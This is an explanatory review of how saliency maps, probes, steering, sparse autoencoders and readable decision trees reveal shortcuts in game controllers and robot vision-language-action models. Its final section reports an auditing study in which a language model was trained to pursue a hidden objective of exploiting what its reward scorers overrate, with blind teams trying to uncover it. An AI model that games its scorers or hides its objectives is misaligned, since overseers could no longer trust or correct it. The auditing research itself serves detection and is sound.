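Greydanus and colleagues made videos of these maps for controllers trained by reward. Their Pong controller beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. After watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. But in the maps, everything except the controller's own paddle, including the ball, had little importance while it set up the shot. They concluded that it had overfitted to this opponent and was exploiting the game's predictability with a precise series of moves.

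That may be right, but the ball might look unimportant for other reasons. The method blurs only the current frame, and this controller had a memory, so it could still have estimated the ball's course from earlier frames. It could also have estimated the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, as other Pong controllers did. Deciding between these explanations would require testing the controller on a modified version of the game.

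In Space Invaders, the maps highlighted individual aliens shortly before the controller shot at them, which looked like aiming. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the maps highlighted part of the wall as the controller began to tunnel through it. In Ms. Pac-Man, weak controllers' maps highlighted the corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, which carried no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

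They also tested the maps in a case where they knew which input should matter. They trained networks to predict an expert's moves and added a few "hint" pixels to the top of each frame that encoded the expert's most probable move. Control networks received random hints. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of network apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly highlighted the hints only for the networks that could use them.

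They then showed 31 students videos of one network of each kind playing Breakout. Without maps, 11 students picked the control network as the more robust one and 15 picked the network that used the hints. With maps, 18 picked the control network and 8 picked the other. This is an improvement, but the same students had already seen the videos without maps, and 13 of the 31 still chose wrongly or couldn't tell. The hints were also an easy case for the maps, because they appeared in a part of the screen that contained nothing else.

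### A tag on the horse pictures

The best-known success comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), which compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. Both recognised horses well on the held-out pictures.

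Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the model. LRP divides each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a share of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5.

The deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider. For some pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's decision weakened greatly, but the deep network's hardly changed. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer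 from "car" to "horse".

People had found the tag by looking at maps one at a time, which is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work. Their method shrinks all the maps for a class to the same small size and groups similar ones. A person then only has to look at a few groups. For horses, the method produced four: horse and rider, a tag in upright pictures, a tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

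The grouping also revealed a fault in the deep network that inspection by eye had missed. The network needed square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of those that weren't square. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how they padded the pictures strongly affected the network's output.

In both cases, the evidence for reliance is the change in the output after the edit. The map showed the researchers where to edit.

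### Wolves in the snow

Another widely cited example comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, a method that explains a single decision by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around that input. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They wanted to know whether people would notice. People often retell the example as if the researchers had discovered unexpectedly that the classifier was detecting snow.

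The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Each saw ten pictures with the classifier's predictions, including a husky on snow that it classified as a wolf and a wolf without snow that it classified as a husky. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations of the predictions.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
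| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped, but almost half the students had suspected without them that the classifier relied on the snow. The experiment also didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so it can't show how often such pictures would make people distrust one.

The same paper includes a stronger test on text. Two classifiers were trained to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on websites about the same subjects, because it relied on features such as authors' names. The second, trained after the researchers had removed many such features, scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. Choosing by held-out score would therefore have picked the classifier that did worse on the websites. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning,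 mostly picked the better one after seeing which words each classifier had used. This is easier with text than with images, because a highlighted word is a single feature and a highlighted patch of an image contains many.

### Maps of networks with random weights

A map should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting at the output, and redrawing the maps after each layer. In a second test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new pictures.

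Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, changed substantially in both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

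With integrated gradients and gradient-times-input, randomising the top layers was enough to scramble which pixels counted for and against the answer, but the maps still visibly showed the outline of the bird in the photograph. This is partly because both methods multiply the input by a gradient. In a picture of a white digit on black, for example, the background pixels are zero, so the map is zero there too and shows the digit's shape whatever the network computes. Someone who expects a good classifier to use that shape will find the map convincing.

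LRP has a similar weakness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that LRP maps still showed a bird's outline even when several blocks of the network had random weights. This doesn't undermine the horse finding, because Lapuschkin and colleagues checked it by editing the pictures.

Later work has questioned how much the randomisation test can show. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed the test on these pictures, and the paper suggests that the test may be too weak to tell good methods from bad. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022), a study of maps for time series, also cautions against ranking methods by this test alone. Researchers still use it as a minimum requirement. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers*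 (2025) reports that randomising its network's weights greatly changed the maps.

### Moving the tunnel

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers had used maps of controllers trained by reward. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 used maps as evidence about a controller's behaviour, with 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the controller had learned, and only three came with further evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that a controller had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

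Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the game state. They used one controller for Breakout and one for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man.

The Breakout controller's map was bright at the tunnel in the bricks, but this was poor evidence that the controller recognised tunnels as such, because the brightness depended heavily on location. Researchers reasoned that if the controller had learned to aim at tunnels, the brightness should follow the tunnel when they moved it sideways. Instead, it faded when they moved the bricks to the left and grew when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

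This also affects an earlier result from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who tracked Breakout controllers through training and found that the ball became important first, then the paddle, and finally the tunnel. They interpreted this order as the emergence of a strategy. But they counted only gaps in the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks as tunnels, so their measurements can't distinguish a response to tunnels from a response to the edges of the wall.

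In maps for Amidar, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. The controller may have been using the score to track its position on its route. Atrey and colleagues tested four changes to the display, in which the score reset now and then, showed random numbers, froze, or counted down. All four changed how much reward the controller earned, typically because it died early. The maps had therefore revealed a real and undesirable dependence on the score. But the score stayed about as bright in every version, and the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27. The maps didn't show how the controller used the score, or which changes would harm it most.

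Their third explanation was that the controller monitored nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to light up on the map as they approached. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between brightness and distance. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations for the five enemies were all between −0.07 and 0.04.

For the tunnels and the enemies, however, Atrey and colleagues measured only how the maps changed, not whether the controller aimed at the moved tunnel or dodged the moved enemy. A controller might do both and still have uneven maps, so the experiments discredit the maps as evidence for the explanations but don't show that the explanations are false.

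### Spurious features the user doesn't know about

The people who planted the hint pixels and the snow knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every picture of one class.

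They tested which networks relied on the addition by adding it to pictures from other classes. A network counted as relying on the tag if adding one switched more than 85% of these pictures to the tagged class, and as normal if none of the additions switched more than 10%.

The next table shows the structural similarity between maps of tagged pictures and an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means identical, and two unrelated pictures score close to 0. In each cell, the first number is for a network that relied on the tag and the second is for one that did not.

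| Type of map | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The first numbers show that the maps did point to a tag when the network used it, but the second numbers are nearly as high. For dog breeds, the gradient maps matched the "tag only" picture slightly better for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that relied on it. A tester who saw such a map could easily mistake a sound network for one that relies on the tag.

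A blurred background was harder to detect than a tag, even for someone who knew about the blur. No map can highlight the tag if none of the pictures a tester inspects contains it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a model before. When the classifier relied on a spurious feature, people who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about spurious features. The maps may have raised some doubt, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. The only group with a median below 3 had been warned and had used a different tool, TCAV. TCAV measures how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user names in advance.

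*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods on unknown spurious features, and argues, more optimistically, that some of these methods may be effective.

### One bright patch, several possible rules

These failures all occur because a map marks a location, and one location can have many properties. Suppose a driving network stops at a traffic light, and its map highlights the lit lamp at the top. The network may be responding to the colour red or to the top lamp being lit. Blurring the lamp removes both cues, so the two rules produce the same map. The rules give different results for a light mounted sideways, or for an edited picture with a green lamp at the top.

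Relations are even harder to show on a map, because the distance between a ball and a paddle isn't located in any pixel. Delfosse and colleagues point out that these maps show that something is important but not why. Viewers fill in the reason themselves and tend to choose one that would make sense for a person. This is why the maps in Delfosse and colleagues' Pong study looked reassuring.

Better-drawn maps wouldn't solve this. Even a map that perfectly measured the effect of every patch would leave the two traffic-light rules indistinguishable.

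### Maps as a source of suspicions

Defenders of maps can accept these criticisms and still argue that a map only needs to suggest what to test. Atrey and colleagues themselves hold this view, and recommend writing each suspicion as a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. The hypothesis states which object the map highlights, which situation the controller has supposedly learned to recognise, and how the controller will behave as a result.

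The horse tag, the aeroplane padding and the missing penalty in Ms. Pac-Man support the reply. In each case researchers used a map, found a fault they hadn't been looking for, and then confirmed it with a direct check. Held-out scores had not revealed the tag or the padding. These are selected successes, though. Nobody has counted how many suspicions from maps are wrong, and the false alarms in the table suggest there could be many. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary test, which takes little effort in a game but much more on a road. Missing a feature is worse, so a clean-looking map is no reason to skip testing.

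In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) build the check into the method. They use an image generator with thousands of internal controls, many of which alter one recognisable property, such as glasses, eyebrows or skin colour. They calculate the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to these controls instead of the pixels, and keep only the controls with the largest gradients. They then adjust each of these in turn and measure how much the output actually changes. If it changes a lot, a vision-language model classifies the altered property as relevant or irrelevant to the task. In one example, changing only the eyebrows or the lighting made a network that detects glasses give the wrong answer.

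This avoids the main weakness of maps because it identifies a property rather than a location. Chen and colleagues report that it exposed shortcuts in highly accurate networks, and found such faults better than a leading method for locating spurious features. They tested it on image classification and detection, not on controllers. The generator's controls don't separate properties perfectly, so adjusting the glasses can slightly change the eyebrows. The properties also come from the generator, and may not match the ones the tested network uses. Sparse autoencoders avoid that mismatch by starting from the network's own internal activity.

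## Looking inside the network

While a network processes an input, each unit outputs a number. The numbers from one layer form a vector h, the layer's internal activity. Researchers can read h to learn what information has reached that layer. To find out whether the action depends on that information, they have to change h and see what the controller does.

### Reading a property with a probe

A linear probe estimates a property y from the activity:

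$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b.$$

Researchers record h on many inputs for which they know y, fit w and b to most of them, and test the probe on the rest. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) fitted probes to four VLAs: OpenVLA, π₀, π₀-FAST and π₀.₅. At the best layer for each property, R² was between 0.81 and 1.00 for the gripper's position and between 0.53 and 0.99 for its orientation. It was lower for the movements the robot was about to make. Some of these models receive measurements of the robot's pose, so a probe may only be recovering an input. OpenVLA does not, so its information about the gripper's position must come from the camera image.

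An untrained copy of the network makes a good control. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to π₀.₅ on a real robot and found every property they looked for. Probe accuracy fell to chance in an untrained copy of the part that produces the robot's movements, so training had put the information there.

As with the hour in thermostat A, that still doesn't show that the controller uses it.

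### Changing the activity

Let u be a direction of length 1 in the space of possible activity. Three common interventions are

$$\text{ablation: } h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u, \qquad \text{patching: } h_B \leftarrow h_A, \qquad \text{steering: } h \leftarrow h + \alpha u.$$

Ablation removes the component of h along u. Patching runs the network on input B but replaces its activity with activity recorded on input A. Steering adds u, scaled by α, to h. Ablating the clock unit stops the heating at night in thermostat B but changes nothing in thermostat A.

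An intervention can put a network into a state it would never reach in normal operation, so the response may be weak evidence of how the network normally works. The usual control is to push the activity equally far in a random direction. If only the chosen direction changes the behaviour, the size of the push alone can't explain the effect. Even then, the effect may appear only at strengths that never occur naturally.

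### Mice, cheese and boxes

Small game-playing networks are easier to study than robots because researchers can rerun the game as often as they like. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the maze controllers that had learned to go to the corner where the cheese usually was. They found eleven channels (internal maps of the maze) that tracked the cheese's location, and they could partly control where the mouse went by editing them. So a controller that often ran to the corner also had a working representation of the cheese, which someone who had only watched it run to the corner could easily have missed. The researchers concluded that it pursued different goals in different situations.

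Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a controller for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*). Their probes could predict where the controller would later move and push boxes from the network's internal activity. That information might have been a by-product of choosing the next move, so they also used the probes' directions to alter the internal plan. The controller's moves changed to match, which is much better evidence that it acts on the plan than the probe results alone.

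### Steering robots

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered VLAs without collecting any extra data to find the directions. In the layers they used, each unit i has an activity f_i and adds a fixed vector w_i to the output:

$$\text{output} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i.$$

Because VLAs are built from language models, the researchers could translate each vector into the words it makes more likely. They picked 10 or 20 units whose words related to speed, set those units' activity to a constant value, and ran the robot.

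In simulation, OpenVLA's arm moved 27.73% farther on average with "fast" units fixed than with "slow" ones. On a real arm controlled by π₀-FAST, fixing "slow" units produced the slowest movements and fixing "low" units produced the lowest paths, but fixing "fast" or "high" units gave results like those of the unmodified controller. Fixing random units had little effect, and adding the word to the instruction had less effect than fixing the units. Each condition on the real arm had only ten runs. The speed test was open-loop, meaning that the unmodified network drove the arm while the researchers compared the movements that the modified networks proposed.

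Buurmeijer and colleagues instead started from a probe and made the smallest change that moves its reading to a target. If the probe reads ŷ and the target is at least y_min, the change is

$$u = (y_{\min} - \hat{y})\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}.$$

With w = (3, 4), a reading of 0.05 and a target of 0.20, the change is 0.15 × (3, 4)/25 = (0.018, 0.024). This raises the reading by 3 × 0.018 + 4 × 0.024 = 0.15, to 0.20. If the reading already meets the target, the method changes nothing, so the activity stays closer to normal than it would with a constant push.

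They tested this on π₀.₅, with 100 simulated runs for the bottle task and 50 real runs for each of the other tasks. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers preferred.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Changed instruction | Fixed units (Häon and colleagues' method) | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a full mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
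| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

By the rule of three, 50 successes out of 50 still allow a failure rate as high as about 6%. For the blender and the oven, the robot only had to handle the right object, not finish the task.

These experiments show that the network's later stages respond to the chosen directions, but not what makes the unmodified robot grasp the mug by its rim. Changing a direction can affect the robot's behavior even if that direction didn't cause the original grasp.

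### Instructions that are readable but unused

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) examines when VLAs ignore their instructions. It compares five VLAs and a smaller controller that takes no instructions, using more than 420,000 runs. The table shows success with the normal instruction and with an empty one on two sets of LIBERO tasks. The scene usually makes the target clear in the "object" tasks but leaves it ambiguous in the "goal" tasks.

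| Model and tasks | Normal instruction | Empty instruction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, object | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, goal | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, object | 93.0% | 70.0% |
| GR00T N1.5, goal | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| π₀.₅, object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| π₀.₅, goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| SmolVLA, object | 89.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the models depended less on the instruction when the scene was clear, though how much less varied widely. Even in clear scenes, SmolVLA never succeeded without an instruction. An empty instruction is an unusual input, so failure with it is hard to interpret. Success despite a wrong instruction is clearer evidence that a model isn't relying on the instruction. X-VLA, another of the models, still completed the original object task in 60–90% of runs when the instruction named a different object. When Grant and colleagues told π₀.₅ not to do a task, it did the task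 anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

Yet in all five VLAs, a probe could identify the type of instruction from the late layers with over 99% accuracy. The information is present but often unused. The probe only had to distinguish types, such as normal, empty or negated, so its accuracy doesn't show that the late layers contain everything the instruction means.

### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant and colleagues also used patching. Like several VLAs, π₀.₅ has two parts: a vision-language model that processes the images and the instruction, and an "action expert" that turns the result into movements. The researchers recorded the action expert's activity while the robot did task A. They then gave the robot a different scene and task B, and overwrote the action expert's activity with the recording at every step. Over 1,968 episodes, the movements matched task A's more closely than task B's 99.6%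 of the time. The figure was 57.0% for GR00T and 52.1% for SmolVLA, where 50% would mean the movements were closer to each task's equally often.

They repeated the experiment on a real arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. With the stacking activity patched in, the arm tried to stack blocks in all 26 runs, although it had been told to move the toy. With the toy activity patched in during the stacking task, it went for the toy in 18 of 26 runs. Random changes of the same size switched the arm to the other task in 1 of 48 runs. The researchers then moved the object by 10–15 cm. The patched arm reached for the old position in all 50 runs and closed its gripper even if nothing was there.

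Grant and colleagues conclude that the network stores movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace, and that this explains why such robots fail when someone moves an object. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. They patched the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, which come just before the movement. Replaying activity from there is close to replaying the recorded movement, so it's not surprising that the arm went to the old position. Without patching, the same robot reached for the object's new position. The earlier tests on LIBERO-PRO, in which unmodified robots reached for an object's old position, are more direct evidence of a memorised location.

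In another of their interventions, on four of the five VLAs, editing the vision-language model's activity at the positions of the instruction made the robot choose the right task without any instruction. Random edits of the same kind and edits taken from the wrong task did not.

### Finding features nobody named

Probes and steering both require somebody to name a property first. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is useful because a layer usually represents more properties than it has units, so each unit takes part in many of them. The autoencoder rewrites the activity x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In a standard version, the encoder, decoder and loss are

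$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W x + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\, u_i, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x).$$

The encoder gives each of m dictionary items an activity a_i, and most of these are zero. The decoder rebuilds x by adding up the corresponding directions u_i, each of length 1. The first part of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt x, and the second penalises using many items. Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions.

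Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activity (0.6, 0.8) equals 0.6 of the first direction plus 0.8 of the second, at a penalty of 1.4λ. It also equals the third direction alone, at a penalty of λ, so training favours the third direction. If (0.6, 0.8) occurs whenever the gripper is about to close, that direction becomes a candidate feature for closing the gripper.

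A dictionary can rebuild a network's activity almost perfectly and still lose information the controller needs. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a dictionary captured 99.8% of the variation in one OpenVLA layer's activity, but replacing that activity with the rebuilt version cut the robot's success rate from 68.0% to 0.2%. OpenVLA rounds each part of a movement to one of 256 values, so a small error can lead it to choose the wrong value, and these errors can build up over a run. The same replacement barely affected π₀.₅, which produces continuous movements.

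### General features and memorised ones

A dictionary item may respond to something general, such as a closing gripper, or only to a few recordings in the training data. According to Ahmed and colleagues, Swann and others found in 2026 that most dictionary items for π₀.₅ and OpenVLA were memorised, meaning active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most a tenth of the items were general, and for OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. A controller could use an item that marks one familiar scene to replay one familiar movement, but the item's existence doesn't show that the controller does so.

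Ahmed and colleagues argue that the result depends on how the dictionary was made. Swann's group averaged the activity over all the image patches, words and planned movements in a frame. Grant and colleagues provide independent evidence that such averaging destroys information. When they averaged π₀.₅'s activity over the 50 steps of a planned movement before fitting a dictionary, the robot's success with the rebuilt activity dropped from 89.9% to 3.3%.

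When Ahmed and colleagues fitted their own dictionaries without averaging, they found items with general meanings. They named items from a fixed list of concepts and kept a name only if the concept was true in at least 90% of the cases where the item was active, including in episodes they hadn't used to choose the name. Some of the names for OpenVLA's items still held on a task not used for fitting or naming. The same procedure found none among the network's individual units or in a dictionary for an untrained copy. Both findings can be right, because a dictionary can contain plenty of general items even if most of its items are memorised.

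Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Ahmed and colleagues fitted two to OpenVLA from different random starts, and the two shared 81–83% of their named items. A builder who finds a suspicious item in one dictionary should therefore check whether it also appears in one trained from a different start.

### Features tied to events

Jin and colleagues looked for dictionary items that become active or inactive at important moments, such as a grasp or a release. They found these moments using only the gripper's path. A program picked the fewest points that stayed close to the real path when joined by straight lines, then grouped similar points from different runs. An item scored high if its activity jumped or dropped at one of these moments.

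They then removed high-scoring items one at a time. If D(a) is the decoder's output for the dictionary activities a, and a′ is the same list with one item set to zero, the new activity is

$$h' = h + D(a') - D(a).$$

This does not change anything the dictionary failed to capture. The table shows success rates averaged over the top three or five items of each kind.

| Part of the network | Nothing removed | Event-related items | Items most active during the task | Random items |
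|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π₀.₅, vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π₀.₅, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

In OpenVLA, the event-related items mattered much more than the others. In π₀.₅'s action expert, removing almost any highly ranked item stopped the robot from succeeding at all. This shows that the controller depends on these items, but reveals little about what they do. Removing an item also harmed performance about as much on other tasks as on the task where the researchers had found it. Many of the items therefore probably support movement in general.

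Milder changes are more informative. Amplifying one item by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, and it still succeeded in all 20 trials. Another item, picked at random, raised the lift by 6.1 cm in a different task, and the robot succeeded in all 30 trials. An item therefore doesn't have to come from the event ranking to be useful for changing the robot's behavior. The researchers haven't yet found a way to choose which item to change, and by how much, to get a desired result.

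### Explaining a failure while it happens

Ahmed and colleagues used their named items to raise an alarm during a run. For each item, they record whether it is active, how often it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has been switching on and off. If z is the list of all these numbers, the alarm score is

$$s = w \cdot z + w_0.$$

The weights w come from earlier successes and failures. Entry j contributes w_j(z_j − z̄_j) to the difference from a normal score, where z̄_j is the entry's average in successful runs. The contributions sum exactly to that difference, so they show which concepts led to the alarm. In the researchers' example, a gripper closes short of a bowl. If the entry for "about to close" is active while the one for "gripper near the bowl" is not, the method attributes the failure to closing too early rather than to an error in locating the bowl.

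On π₀.₅ in simulation, the alarm caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A similar alarm that used the full activity caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. On the real robot, neither alarm's main version was clearly better than chance, partly because the operator ended failing runs about two seconds after they went wrong. The best of the versions chosen in advance caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove.

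The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. A language model turned each list of concepts into a short diagnosis, which named the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and about a third of cases for π₀.₅. A simple rule using the same record did about as well. The contributions also explain only why the score rose. To show that a missing feature caused a failure, someone would have to switch it on during the run and see whether the robot then succeeded.

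Ahmed and colleagues did use steering to check the names. In OpenVLA, they forced items named after a direction of movement to stay active. For 12 of 14 such items, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π₀.₅, the arm moved along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Forcing the item for "move in the +x direction" cut the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%, while forcing random items resulted in a share of 48%. The item's name correctly described when it was active, but not the effect of forcing it to stay active.

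### When a search finds nothing

A controller may still rely on a shortcut even if a builder looks inside its network and finds none. Disabling one part can miss an influence that several parts share, as with some of the cells in Thompson's circuit. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single dictionary item had no effect for 28–92% of the concept–task combinations they tried. They attribute this to the network storing each concept in several items.

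A dictionary can also split one property across many items. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a position varies smoothly, while each item in an ordinary dictionary has a single direction. The dictionary therefore uses many items, each active in one part of the range of positions, and none of them is recognizable as "position". The paper instead groups items into blocks of three that are active together. To make a VLA called MolmoAct2 reach for a different object by editing what it saw, the method had to change 20.4 blocks on average, compared with 36.3 items of an ordinary dictionary. But each block contains three numbers, so the method changed more numbers in total, and it reproduced less of the intended effect (84.6% against 97.3%).

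The same paper shows that an internal feature can be traced to the training data behind it. The researchers started with a feature for recovering after a failed attempt and identified the pieces of training data that had most influenced it. When they masked these pieces, less than 1.4% of the total, and retrained the robot, it no longer recovered. A builder who found a shortcut feature might be able to trace and remove its source in the same way, though nobody has reported doing this for a shortcut.

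The search is also limited by which names are available for items in the dictionary. Ahmed and colleagues' list covered the gripper, the objects, the stage of the task and the next movement, but not the camera's position, which controlled the choice of task in Xing and colleagues' robot. The dictionary could have contained an item for that shortcut that never received a name.

### Controllers built to be readable

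Builders can avoid some of this investigation by restricting the controller from the start. A concept bottleneck first turns the input x into a list of properties that people understand, c = g(x), then chooses the action from that list alone, a = f(c). The readable controllers in Delfosse and colleagues' Pong study are concept bottlenecks. On nine Atari games, they scored about as well as ordinary controllers or better, although existing software supplied their list of objects.

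A bottleneck can show that a controller does not use a feature. If colour isn't on the bottleneck's list of features, and nothing on the list reveals it, the action can't depend on colour. The second condition is harder to meet, because correlated features can be inferred from each other.

If the rule f is itself a network, builders can convert it into a decision tree, as in the Pong study. In principle, a tree can copy a network of ReLU units exactly. The exact tree may need a separate branch for every combination of active and inactive units, and 30 units have over a billion combinations. In practice, builders train a much smaller tree to imitate the network, which is called distillation. How faithful the tree T is to the network π can be measured by how often they choose the same action:

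$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[T(x_i) = \pi(x_i)\big].$$

Even high agreement between the tree and the network can be misleading. If they agree in 99% of states and the disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree throughout a run of 200 decisions is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. After a disagreement, the tree may reach states that the network would have avoided. Agreement in familiar states is also weak evidence of agreement in unfamiliar ones. Cyranka and colleagues' ten-neuron copy of a pendulum controller nearly matched the original in the training simulator but did much worse in an altered one. A copy could also leave out the shortcut that a builder is looking for if the shortcut rarely affects the action in the states used for distillation.

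Training a tree directly as the controller removes the gap between the copy and the original. But a tree uses yes-or-no tests, such as whether a distance is above 5. Moving the threshold slightly usually changes no results, so the gradient is zero and ordinary gradient descent can't adjust the threshold. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) keeps the yes-or-no tests when the tree makes a decision, but calculates the gradient as if each result changed smoothly with the threshold. This lets training adjust all the tests together, whereas standard methods choose them one at a time. SYMPOL, Marton's version of the method for controllers, trains the tree by reward.

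One SYMPOL controller had learned a fixed goal position, a case of goal misgeneralization. In an ordinary network, someone would have had to think of moving the goal to discover this. Reading a decision tree can reveal it sooner, because a controller can't respond to a moved goal if none of its conditions depend on the goal's location. This works only if the tree is small enough to read and its inputs mean something to a person, unlike the brightness of a single camera pixel.

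### A blind test

In most of these studies the researchers knew which feature they were looking for, which makes it easier to find. In a harder test, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to do whatever the systems that score such models tend to overrate, then asked four teams who didn't know this objective to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one without did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and carefully chosen conversations, so the result doesn't show how much the internal methods contributed on their own.

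The same kind of test would work for controllers. Xing and colleagues have shown how to plant a shortcut in a robot by pairing camera positions with tasks. An organiser could train some robots with such a shortcut and others without, then give them to teams that don't know which are which or what the shortcut is. The robots without the shortcut would show how often a method raises a false alarm. The organiser could easily check each team's answer by moving the camera and seeing which task the robot carries out.
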